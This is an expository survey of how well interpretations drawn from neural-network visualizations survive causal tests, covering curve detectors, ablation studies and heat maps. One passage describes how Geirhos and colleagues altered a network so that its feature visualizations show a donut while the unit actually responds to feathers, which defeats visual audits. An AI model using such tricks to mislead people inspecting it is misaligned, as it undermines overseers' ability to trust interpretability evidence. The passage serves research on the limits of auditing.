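# How often interpretations drawn from neural-network visualizations survive causal testing

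## What a visualization shows and what a causal test adds

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good, but nobody writes the rules the network follows, so researchers have to work out what the numbers do. Early networks were small enough to read by hand. According to *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a history and survey of the field by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), researchers turned to visualization in the 2000s, when networks had become too large for that. Visualization remains a common first step.

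A visualization suggests a hypothesis about how a network works. For example, an image full of wheels suggests that some part of the network detects wheels, and a heat map that highlights a dog's face suggests that the network recognized the dog by its face. Researchers have tested many such hypotheses by changing the network or its input and checking whether the output changed as predicted. How often the hypotheses hold up matters in practice because interpretability findings can serve as evidence in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

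### The parts of a network

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its input numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights. A unit is one neuron or channel whose activation a researcher can read as a single number for a whole input or for one position in it. Channels are found mostly in image networks, where each channel responds to the same small pattern at every position in the image.

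Modern language models are transformers, and their layout matters for what follows. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector per token that runs through all the layers. Researchers call the sequence of these vectors the residual stream. In the notation of Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), whose *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* is a guide for newcomers, each layer *l* updates the stream *h* by addition:

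h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

Here *a* is what the attention heads contribute and *f* is what a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, contributes. Because layers add to the stream instead of overwriting it, a component in layer 3 can influence layer 20 directly.

Attention heads move information between tokens. For the current token, a head scores that token and every earlier one, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses the weights to average vectors it computed from those tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for each possible next token.

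### Kinds of picture and kinds of test

A visualization is any display of a network's internals, or of what influences them, that a person reads to form a hypothesis. The best-known kind is feature visualization, in which a program starts from noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise a chosen unit's activation as high as possible, until the image fills with, say, wheels. A heat map colours each part of an input by how much it seems to matter to the output, as in the example of the dog's face. An attention pattern displays a head's attention weights, and might show that at each verb the head puts most of its weight on the subject. A list of top-activating texts contains the passages that activate a unit most; if all of them are in French, the unit looks like a French detector. A plot of activations reduces long vectors to points in two or three dimensions, where the days of the week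 might form a ring.

Circuit diagrams are more ambitious. They use boxes and arrows to show a circuit, which is a set of network components and connections said to carry out a given behaviour. Rai and colleagues give the example of a two-head circuit for continuing repeated text. The model receives the name "Dursley" as the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". One head marks each token with the token before it, so "urs" is marked as following "D". When "D" appears again, another head finds that mark and makes the model more likely to predict "urs" next.

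Two tools produce much of the material for such displays. A probe is a simple model trained to read a property off a network's activations, for instance a linear classifier that predicts from one layer whether the text is French. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a model trained to rewrite a network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a longer list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder adds up the dictionary directions in those proportions to rebuild the vector. Training minimizes

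(error of the rebuilt vector)² + λ × (sum of the coefficients' sizes)

where λ sets how hard the penalty pushes coefficients to zero. Each direction is an SAE feature. Researchers interpret it as they would a neuron, from its top-activating texts, and usually find it easier to read, because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Nothing in the standard objective, though, rewards directions that the network itself relies on.

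A causal test changes something in the network, the input or the training data and compares the result with a prediction. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average or to a value from another input. For example, a researcher might zero the head that finds the repeated "D" and check whether the model still completes the name. Activation patching replaces an activation from one run with the activation from a run on a different input. Rai and colleagues illustrate it with the prompts "The capital city of France is" and "The capital city of Italy is". The researcher stores the activations from the France run, then swaps one component's stored activation into the Italy run. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that component carries something that distinguishes the two prompts.

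Steering adds a direction to a network's activations, or sets a feature to a chosen value, to change its output. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) describes an early case in which Radford and colleagues found a neuron that tracked the sentiment of product reviews. When they fixed its value at one, the model produced positive text. A controlled data experiment leaves the network's internals unchanged and uses inputs or training sets built so that the true cause of the behaviour is known or can be isolated, such as photographs with wheels pasted onto a blank background.

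### Three claims that one picture can suggest

Someone who sees wheels in a feature visualization may make any of three kinds of claim. A response claim is about what activates a component, such as "this unit fires for wheels". A use claim is that the network's output depends on the component or on the information in it, such as "the network needs this unit to recognize cars". A mechanism claim is about the steps by which the network computes its output. For example, the network might detect wheels and windows separately, then raise the score for "car" only if the windows are above the wheels.

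Drawing on neuroscience, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make finer distinctions in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They separate information that a system merely represents from information that its computation uses, whether a component matters from what it does, and what each component does from how several components work together. They have good evidence for the first distinction. In human vision, experimenters can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorize the object.

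Hu and colleagues also describe an experiment in mice that shows how much more evidence a claim about mechanism needs. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neural activity in the motor cortex of both hemispheres predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one hemisphere, the activity was disrupted but quickly recovered. When they silenced both, it had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Together, the results suggest that either hemisphere can maintain the plan and restore the other, though neither result would have been enough evidence alone.

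### Pearl's ladder

The computer scientist Judea Pearl explains in general terms why evidence for one kind of claim does not carry over to the next. His *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels.

Association concerns what we can infer about Y from seeing X. It is typically written P(y | x), the probability of y among the cases where x occurred. Intervention concerns the effect of an action, such as what happens to a headache if I take aspirin. Pearl writes it P(y | do(x)), the probability of y when someone sets x from outside. Counterfactuals concern a single case that has already happened, such as whether the aspirin stopped my headache. Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. For instance, a shop cannot predict from its sales records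 what will happen if it doubles its prices, because the customers in those records were reacting to other prices under other conditions. More records of the same kind do not help.

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the ladder to a language model's refusals of harmful requests. If activations at some layer predict refusal, a researcher may conclude that refusal can be decoded there, but not that the layer computes it. If editing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may conclude that the edit works under the tested conditions. It does not follow that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the edit will work against a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get around refusals). At the top of the ladder, showing that a particular edit would have produced a refusal on one prompt does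 not support conclusions about other prompts without a further model of how the parts interact.

A researcher can rerun a prompt with one activation changed and everything upstream identical, whereas nobody can rerun a patient's headache without the aspirin. The researcher can therefore often compute what would happen under a fully specified edit. The harder part is deciding which edit corresponds to a concept, such as "the same prompt, but without the idea of harm", and what to hold fixed while making it.

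A feature visualization also goes partly beyond correlation. *What is Missing?* (2026) describes it as an intervention on the input, chosen to maximize one neuron's activation. This gives causal evidence about what activates the neuron but not about how the neuron affects the network's output, and most of the problems start with that gap.

### Two wheel units

A toy network makes the gap concrete. Units A and B both have activation 4 when a photograph contains a wheel and 0 when it does not. The network computes

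car score = 0 × A + 1 × B

and answers "car" when the score is above 2. Feature visualization would produce wheels for both units, and the top-activating photographs would be identical.

| Photograph | Edit | A | B | Car score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | none | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Wheel | set A to 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Wheel | set B to 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| No wheel | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No wheel | set A to 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
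| No wheel | set B to 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The picture of unit A is accurate and the response claim holds, but ablating A does not change the output, so the use claim fails. Mueller and colleagues measure this kind of importance as an indirect effect, which is the output with the component at its natural value minus the output with the component set to some other value. On a wheel photograph, the indirect effect is 4 − 4 = 0 for zeroing A and 4 − 0 = 4 for zeroing B.

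Observation alone would not have revealed the difference. Suppose half of the photographs contain wheels. Then P(car | A = 4) is 1 and P(car | A = 0) is 0, a perfect association. But P(car | do(A = 0)) and P(car | do(A = 4)) are both 0.5, the rate at which the network answers "car" anyway. The wheel in the photograph determines both A and the answer, and A does not affect the answer.

The claim that the network uses B holds, but it does not establish how the network uses B. Suppose a researcher cannot read the weights and has only wheel photographs that show a road. The score might be B, or it might be B multiplied by a road detector that equals 1 in all of those photographs. Zeroing B takes the score from 4 to 0 in both cases. To tell them apart, the researcher needs a wheel on a blank background, where the score would be 4 in the first case and 0 in the second.

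### What counts as surviving a test

A causal test can settle a claim only after someone has turned it into a prediction. The prediction must name the component, the edit, the inputs, the quantity to measure, the direction and smallest size of change that would count, and the comparison that stands for "no effect". These must all be fixed before anyone looks at the results. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, gives the reason: a claim that misses a numerical threshold set in advance has failed, and nobody can quietly replace it with a weaker claim that would have passed. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), which studies which learned rules survive a model's pretraining, applies this practice strictly. Every metric, threshold and predicted direction went into version control before the relevant data existed or before anyone had read it. Predictions are recorded as passed,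 failed or unscoreable, and an unscoreable prediction is never counted as a pass or a failure.

An effect can also be real but unrelated to the claim, and controls help detect this. Damaging almost any part of a network can hurt its output, so an ablation needs to be compared with ablations of random components of the same kind. Pushing activations far enough in any direction changes the output, so steering needs to be compared with an equally large push in a random direction. A visualization that looks much the same when the network is untrained cannot show anything the network has learned.

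Sometimes a random direction is too easy an opponent. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, asked whether a language model's explanation of its answer draws on what actually caused the answer. The cause was planted: a sentence reporting that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option, which raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. In one model Eftekharizadeh found a direction that recovered the planted cue almost perfectly (R² of 0.95), and intervening on it had a clearly larger effect than intervening on a random direction matched for geometry. Many papers would have stopped there. Eftekharizadeh then ran the same fitting procedure with the cue labels scrambled, so that the resulting direction could not identify the cue, and this direction reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect. The quantity that bears on the claim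 is the difference:

specificity = effect of the target edit − effect of the matched control edit

With predictions and controls in place, a claim can receive one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | What has to happen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The predicted change appears, at the stated size or larger, and exceeds the change under the controls | "The car score depends on B": zeroing B lowers the score from 4 to 0, and zeroing other units leaves it at 4 |
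| Revised | The claim fails as stated but holds in a narrower or altered form | "B responds to wheels": plates and clocks activate it as well, so it responds to round objects |
| Refuted | The predicted change does not appear in a test able to detect it | "The car score depends on A": zeroing A does nothing, while the same procedure detects the effect of B |
| Unresolved | Sound tests conflict, or the controls produce so much of the effect that the result cannot decide the claim | "The car score depends on C": setting C to zero lowers the score, setting it to its average does not |

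When a claim is revised to fit the data that refuted it, the new version needs a separate test before it counts as confirmed. An experiment that fails its validity checks neither supports nor refutes a claim.

Causal tests confirm or refute individual claims drawn from a visualization. Units A and B have the same feature visualization, and it can't usefully be called right or wrong about A, because the response claim is confirmed and the use claim is refuted. Eftekharizadeh's scrambled control counts against only one direction at one place in one model. The broader claim that the explanation somehow draws on the cue remains open, since the cue could have its influence through an untested pathway. Eftekharizadeh calls such a claim "not established", which is weaker than "false".

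### Why pictures persuade, and what to ask of them

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos argue that a vivid graphic produces a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it depicts the network faithfully. Part of the problem is that people apply intuitions from two or three dimensions to spaces with thousands. For example, a bell curve has most of its mass near the middle, but in high dimensions the same distribution has nearly all of its mass in a thin shell at a fixed distance from the centre.

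They use an example from the researcher Ferenc Huszár to show how this can make a feature visualization misleading. If a neuron responds to random noise, which looks like television static, a program searching for its optimal input may return a plain grey square, because grey is the centre and peak of the distribution. The optimization has worked correctly, but it gives the reader the wrong idea, because the images that actually activate the neuron look nothing like a grey square.

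Leavitt and Morcos also criticize the reliance on human inspection. People who inspect pictures by eye can pick the striking ones, knowingly or not, and can see in them what they already believed. Nobody can inspect enough pictures to cover all the models, inputs and settings to which a claim is supposed to apply. Leavitt and Morcos advise being more suspicious of an interpretation the more intuitive it feels.

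The proposed remedy is falsifiability: a hypothesis must rule out some possible result. A hypothesis about feature-selective neurons can be strengthened in stages. The claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how networks function is very weak, because no experiment could contradict it. The claim that such neurons should exist if selectivity matters is testable but still weak, since finding them doesn't show whether the network needs them. The prediction that ablating them should lower accuracy is better. The strong version predicts that ablating neurons selective for curves will hurt accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also includes a rival hypothesis: if the network relies more on patterns spread over many neurons, removing a direction across neurons should hurt more than removing single units. A feature visualization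 alone can support only the weak version, by establishing that the selective neuron exists.

A natural reply is that visualizations were only ever meant to suggest hypotheses. Leavitt and Morcos largely agree, calling intuition indispensable as a first step and noting that one method can supply a hypothesis for others to test. Rai and colleagues also see visualization as a way to generate hypotheses, but warn that claims based on it need further experiments. In *Zoom In*, the article that launched much of the work on circuits, Olah and colleagues (2020) compare visualization to the instruments that let earlier sciences see the world in a new way, and they make specific claims about networks that others could test.

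The reply justifies looking at pictures, but it is a weaker defence of published claims. If a paper shows the picture and calls the unit the network's wheel detector, most readers will conclude that the network uses the unit to detect wheels, which nobody has tested. The reply also assumes that pictures are good at suggesting hypotheses, which is an empirical question. Researchers should treat a method very differently if half of its suggestions survive causal testing than if only one in fifty does.

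In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) grant that causal work comes closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard than heat maps do, but argue that many causal claims are also hard to falsify. Editing a feature often changes several behaviours at once, so its specific job stays unclear. The same edit can work on one input and fail on a similar one. Several different features can also each appear to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose among them. If a claim is compatible with all of these results, an experiment is unlikely to refute it. Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and none clearly meets all three criteria. SAEs and probes get a "maybe" on falsifiability, and attention fails every criterion.

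In their worked example, a model translating into Spanish has to choose a gender for "the doctor". Suppose that in the available data every doctor is male and every man is a doctor, and that one neuron controls whether the model writes the masculine article "el". The neuron may represent "doctor", in which case the model is inferring gender from profession, or it may represent "male", in which case the model may not be biased. Ablating the neuron removes "el" in both cases, so telling them apart requires a sentence about a female doctor or a man in another job.

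Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that "validation is not identification", meaning that measuring what changed after an intervention does not show why that change singles out the proposed mechanism. Showing that is a separate step, which rests on assumptions such as that patching one pathway does not activate a dormant parallel one. Small audits by Lin and Liu and by Joshi and colleagues suggest that papers often omit this step. Lin and Liu want authors to list such assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if it were false. For the neuron in the translation example, that would mean stating that "doctor" and "male" always occurred together in the data, then finding sentences in which they don't.

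## Claims that a unit in an image model detects a particular thing

Real image classifiers contain many units like the two wheel units in the toy network. Researchers have looked at pictures of them and labelled them detectors of curves, dog heads, beds or waterfalls. Much of this work concerns InceptionV1, a 2014 classifier that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Experiments have given quite different results for the response claims and the use claims behind labels like "waterfall detector".

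### How the pictures are made

The version of feature visualization that most later studies tested comes from *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article by Chris Olah and two colleagues. It usually works on a whole channel. Let *a(x)* be the channel's activation on image *x*, averaged over all positions. In outline, the program looks for the image that maximizes

a(x) − λR(x)

where *R(x)* is a penalty on images that look unnatural and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

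The program starts from random noise and computes the gradient, which is how much the objective would rise if each pixel's value increased slightly. It moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the objective, then repeats the process with the new image. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. A unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of pixels, so its gradient is its weights, and the image turns into a picture of them. For deeper units, the gradient changes as the image changes.

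Without the penalty, the result often looks like noise even though it activates the unit strongly. Researchers therefore push the search towards images that resemble photographs. They may blur the image between steps, penalize large differences between neighbouring pixels, or shift the image slightly before each step so that only patterns that activate the unit at several positions remain. Some versions produce several images at once and favour differences between them, in case the unit responds to more than one thing. A person then looks at the results, usually next to the photographs that activate the unit most, and names what they have in common.

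The picture therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of penalty. It also shows only what activates the unit most strongly. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) points out that the picture may leave out patterns that activate the unit to 70 percent of its maximum.

### Curve detectors

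The most thoroughly tested label is "curve detector". InceptionV1 has ten units in an early layer whose feature visualizations show curves, each at a different angle. The team behind *Zoom In* spent months on them, partly because curves are easy to draw and so easy to experiment with. They split the label into four claims:

- Causality: the units respond to curves, and not to something that tends to accompany curves.
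- Generality: they respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures.
- Purity: they have no meaningful second function.
- Family: together they cover every orientation.

Feature visualization gives some evidence of causality, because the program added everything in the image to raise the unit's activation. The team got curves every time, even when they rewarded variety. But many of the photographs that most activated unit 379 showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. Simple computer-drawn curves are better evidence than the photographs because they contain no clocks, and they raised activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above their average on photographs.

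Purity was harder to establish. Some units in InceptionV1 clearly lack it, such as one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To test unit 379, a member of the team hand-labelled more than 800 images from across the unit's whole range of activation, without seeing the activations. The labels were "curve", "imperfect curve", "opposing curve" (one turned by more than 45 degrees) and "unrelated". The strongest activations came from curves. But the unit activates in about 11 percent of cases, usually weakly, and the labeller could see no curve in many of the weakly activating images. When the team weighted images by how much they added to the unit's average activation, curves and imperfect curves made up 55 percent.

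The team attributed much of the remainder to faint curves that the labeller had missed, because visualizations of what had activated the unit in those images showed curves. I would give this little weight on its own, since the visualizations were of the previous layer, where the unit's main inputs are themselves early curve and line detectors.

 The claim of purity holds for strong activations, and it remains unresolved for weak ones.

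The team also used drawings to test how generally the units respond to curves. They varied the curves' radius, orientation and colour, and drew both filled and unfilled shapes. The units responded across a wide range of radii, and colour and brightness mostly had little effect. The units also responded partially to straight edges at the right angle and to one side of a sharp corner. Some barely visible changes in a drawing shifted the activation by several standard deviations. The units therefore respond to curves in general, but less reliably than their label suggests.

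To test the claim that the units form a family, the team rotated photographs that activated one unit. As its response faded, the unit for the next orientation began to respond. The ten units nearly covered the full circle of orientations, but left two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. Units that respond to curves in two different orientations partly filled these gaps.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, found an explanation for the gaps. Gorton trained SAEs on five early layers and repeated the test with drawn curves. Some SAE features matched the known curve units, and others responded to orientations that no single unit covered. The network had apparently represented these curves as combinations of units, so examining one unit at a time would miss them. One of the double-curve units split mainly into three features: a left curve, a right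 curve and a remaining double curve. Gorton suspected that the third was an SAE error, and it shrank when the sparsity penalty increased. Gorton presents examples and does not claim to be systematic, but they suggest that the network covers more orientations than its individual curve units do, which would revise the family claim.

The same team also claimed to have found the mechanism in the weights, where early curve detectors excite a later one at positions along the later unit's curve. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this account by building a network with weights set by hand instead of by training. Its artificial curve units responded to drawn curves much as the real ones did, across a range of radii and orientations, but they handled varied colours and textures poorly. This shows that the proposed steps are enough to produce a curve detector. It is weaker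 evidence that InceptionV1 uses only those steps, because the real units also have many small weights whose role the team did not understand.

*Zoom In* gives seven arguments for curve detectors, but none involves removing them and measuring the effect on classification. The closest is the observation, based on weights, that the later units that receive input from curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and other curved shapes.

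### Selective units and important units

If a unit responds almost only to waterfalls, it is natural to assume that the network needs it. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested a general version of this assumption. They measured how selective each unit was for one class of image:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

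Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all the others. A unit that averages 9 on waterfalls and 1 on everything else scores 8/10, or 0.8. The researchers then set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the network's error on test images rose.

A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much harm removing it did. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and harm was 0.095, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm. Early layers accounted for most of that negative correlation. In a larger ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more harm than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units,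 or finding the input that most activates a single unit, might be misleading. They also noted that they measured selectivity for classes, not features. Curves appear in many classes, so a curve detector could score low on their measure.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong quantity to measure. They worked with AlexNet, an older classifier, trained to recognize 365 kinds of place. If removing a unit lowers accuracy on one class by 50 percentage points and leaves the rest unchanged, overall accuracy falls by only 50/365, or about 0.14 points. Their results were close to this example. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls cut accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points and also lowered it on classes such as fountains and hot springs. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered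 accuracy on youth hostels and bedrooms.

Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity does not predict how much removing it reduces overall accuracy, but they found that it does predict the drop for the class most affected. With 365 classes, the largest drop will look large partly by chance. However, the affected classes matched the units' visualizations, and removing random sets of units had a negligible effect, which suggests that chance does not fully explain the result. Removing the ten most informative units for a class reduced accuracy on that class by more than 40 points on average.

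Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, replaced the human labeller with a procedure called network dissection. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 1 percent. A separate model marked where each of 1,825 visual concepts appeared, and the unit got the label of the concept with the best overlap:

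IoU = (area in both regions) / (area in either region)

A unit labelled "airplane" had an IoU of only 9 percent, but a simple threshold on its activation distinguished airplanes from other objects in new data from ImageNet with 85.6 percent balanced accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The network had been trained to classify scenes and had never been given a label for airplanes.

Bau and colleagues then removed units from the last convolutional layer, which has 512 units. The four whose individual removal most reduced accuracy at recognizing ski resorts were detectors for snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table compares several ablations. Accuracy for ski resorts is measured on a two-way task in which chance is 50 percent.

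| Study | Units removed | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on specific classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | One "bed" unit | 50.6% to 50.4% | Youth hostel down 23 points, bedroom down 15 |
| Bau and colleagues | 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.3% to 52.6% | Ski resort 81.4% to 53.5% |
| Bau and colleagues | 492 least important for ski resorts | 53.3% to 2.1% | Ski resort 81.4% to 77.7% |

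The pattern held across all 365 classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0 percent on average. The researchers ranked the units on training images and tested their removal on separate images, so the result isn't due to picking units that happened to matter in the test set. But they chose the units by their effect and looked at the labels afterwards. The experiment therefore confirms that each class depends on a few units, but only indirectly supports the idea that you can identify those units from their labels.

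Their work on an image generator comes closer to testing the labels. In a network that generates pictures of churches, removing 20 units associated with trees eliminated more than half of the tree pixels and left other objects intact. The network also filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Activating 20 door units added doors to buildings, but not to trees or the sky. The effect of a door unit therefore depends on what surrounds it, which is not part of its label.

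A later paper, *Much Easier Said than Done* (Hayne, Suresh and colleagues, 2022), helps explain why selectivity alone predicts so little. The researchers removed groups of units from four image classifiers. The units that linear probes picked out overlapped only weakly with those whose removal did damage. Selectivity combined with average activity predicted the damage better. This makes sense because setting a unit to zero changes little if the unit was usually near zero.

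A strongly active unit can lower the network's score for its own answer. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, estimated how much each channel raised or lowered the output and looked for groups of channels that contribute together. In one ImageNet classifier, removing 2 percent of the channels, chosen by contribution, greatly reduced accuracy on black widow spiders but left other classes largely unaffected. Across classes, contribution was a more reliable guide than activation to which channels to target.

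Ablating a unit doesn't show whether the network needed to develop selective units in the first place, because the remaining units were trained to work with the missing one. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos instead penalized class selectivity during training. The networks mostly didn't need it, and some performed better without it. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that suppressing selectivity in the first epochs (passes through the training data) impairs learning. These results are compatible with the waterfall experiment, because a trained network can depend on its waterfall unit even if another network could have learned to recognize waterfalls without one.

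### What people can predict from the pictures

A picture that explains a unit's responses should help a person predict them. Borowski and colleagues showed participants pictures meant to explain a unit in InceptionV1, then asked which of two new photographs activated it strongly. They made the task as easy as possible by taking one photograph from the top of the unit's activation range and the other from the bottom. Participants chose correctly 82 percent of the time with feature visualizations, where guessing would give 50 percent. They chose correctly 92 percent of the time with photographs that strongly activated the unit, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. Experts did no better than lay people, and units that researchers had picked for being interpretable were not significantly easier than random ones.

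The usual argument for feature visualization is that it isolates causes. A photograph of a dog contains both eyes and a face, whereas a synthesized image should contain only what the unit responds to. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this with an intervention in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two versions of a photograph that activated a unit, each with a square covering a different part. One square reduced the activation as much as possible, and the other as little as possible. Participants had to say which version activated the unit more.

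| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Feature visualizations | 68% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs, or a mixture of photographs and visualizations | 66 to 67% |
| No reference images | 60% |

Feature visualizations helped a little, but no more than ordinary photographs. Always choosing the version that left the main object visible would have scored 63 percent. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the crowd workers. The squares were all the same size and could not always cover exactly what mattered, which limited how well anyone could do. People did better when the two placements had very different effects. Even so, the experiment counts against the claim that feature visualizations give people a special understanding of causes, though it does not show that the visualizations misrepresent the units.

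### How much a maximum can reveal

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that the pictures can in fact be wrong. They altered InceptionV1 so that a unit responded to feathers in photographs but produced a feature visualization of a donut. Let *F* be the activation of an existing feather unit and *D* that of a donut unit. A small added classifier outputs *E* = 1 for photographs and *E* = 0 for synthesized images. The new unit computes

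A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and *k* is very large. On a photograph, the first term vanishes and A equals F. During feature visualization, the second term vanishes and A equals D, so the program draws a donut. The classifier's job is easy because the search starts from noise and never passes through anything like a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues applied the trick to every unit in the last layer, and accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. With a second method, they made all 512 units in a layer of another network produce nearly the same picture, at no cost in accuracy.

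Someone has to build such a network on purpose, so the result matters most to an auditor who does not trust the developer. Geirhos and colleagues studied an ordinary network, InceptionV1, by comparing how it processes photographs and visualizations of the same class. They measured how similar the activations were in each layer, on a scale where 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class. Visualizations scored around 0 through the first two thirds of the network, which means a synthesized cat was about as similar to a photographed cat as a photographed airplane was. Similarity rose only in the last third.

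Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. Their test supports this conclusion about mechanism, at least for the last-layer units they studied. It provides less evidence about what a unit responds to, because a visualization and a photograph could share the few activations that determine the unit's response and differ in most of the others.

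They also proved a theorem about what a maximum can reveal in principle. Suppose a reader knows the images that activate a unit most and least, along with the two activation values, and uses some rule to predict the unit's activation on every other image. For any such rule and any unit, there is another possible unit with exactly the same visualization for which the rule is wrong on some image by at least

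(highest activation − lowest activation) / 2

Always guessing the midpoint would do just as well. The theorem holds for neural networks in general, and the researchers proved similar results for several simpler kinds of function. Guarantees are possible only under very strong assumptions, such as that the activation is a straight-line function of a single input number.

This worst-case result rules out a guarantee based on the visualization alone, but it does not imply that real units are as unpredictable as the ones in the proof. Participants in the first prediction experiment scored 82 percent with visualizations and near chance without pictures, so the visualizations gave them some information about real units. The theorem also does not apply to someone who has read the weights or tested the unit on many other images, as the curve-detector team did. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using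 feature visualization for exploration and confirming the findings with other methods.

### Causes that the usual pictures leave out

Some units respond to the absence of something, and a search for the highest activation cannot show what has to be absent. *What is Missing?* describes channels that respond to one dog breed and are suppressed by features of similar breeds. To find these features, the researchers searched for the image patches that lowered activation most. They then pasted the patches into a corner of the 100 photographs that most activated each channel. In the classifier VGG19, this lowered average activation from 2.98 to 0.94, while random patches lowered it to 2.68. The effect was also clear in a second convolutional network, but smaller in a vision transformer. A label such as "border collie detector" may therefore be true but leave out the features that suppress the channel.

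The omission can matter in practice. The same researchers trained a classifier on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it. A standard correction discouraged the network from treating the patch as a sign that a lesion was benign, but the network still treated a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. When the researchers added patches to photographs of malignant lesions, the network classified 17 percent of them correctly. Penalizing the network for relying on missing patches as well raised its accuracy on these photographs to 43 percent.

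In vision transformers, the place where a feature is most active can also differ from the part of the image that caused the activation, because attention moves information between parts of the image. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe an SAE feature they call "Despair". In one image its activation peaked on a patch of background floor, but when they traced the activation back to the input, it came mainly from some spilled pills. To check the method, they added patches of the original image to a blank one in order of importance. The feature's activation recovered faster when they ranked patches by traced influence than by activation.

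Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand. Features whose most active patches did not match their causes were rare in early layers but made up about 14 percent in layer 22. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective. The name "Despair" is also a human interpretation of a feature they observed activating when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face.

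## Heat maps that claim to show where an image model looked

A heat map, also called a saliency or attribution map, concerns a single decision, whereas a feature visualization describes what a unit responds to across many images. If the colour is concentrated on a dog's face, most readers make a use claim, namely that the model used the face to reach its answer. This claim predicts that altering the face would change the answer more than altering an equally large piece of background.

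Engineers rely on such claims when they look for shortcuts, features that predict the right answer in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. The best-known success is the discovery that a classifier recognized horses by a copyright tag on the photographs.

### Four ways to compute a map

Let *S(x)* be the network's score for one class, such as "dog", on image *x*. The simplest map is the gradient:

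map(x) = ∂S/∂x

A gradient map scores each pixel by its gradient, which measures how much the model's output changes when that pixel changes slightly. Feature visualization computes the same kind of gradient for a unit's activation, but uses it to adjust the image. Gradient maps are usually speckled and hard to read. They can also miss important pixels, because an output that has levelled off no longer responds to small changes.

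To compute a gradient, a program works backwards from the score through the layers, and at each ReLU it passes the signal on only if the unit was active. Guided backpropagation also requires the signal itself to be positive, which produces a crisp picture of the object.

Integrated gradients compares the image with a baseline *b*, often a black image:

map(x) = (x − b) × (average gradient of S on the straight line from b to x)

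The pixel scores add up to S(x) − S(b), so the map divides the whole change in the score among the pixels.

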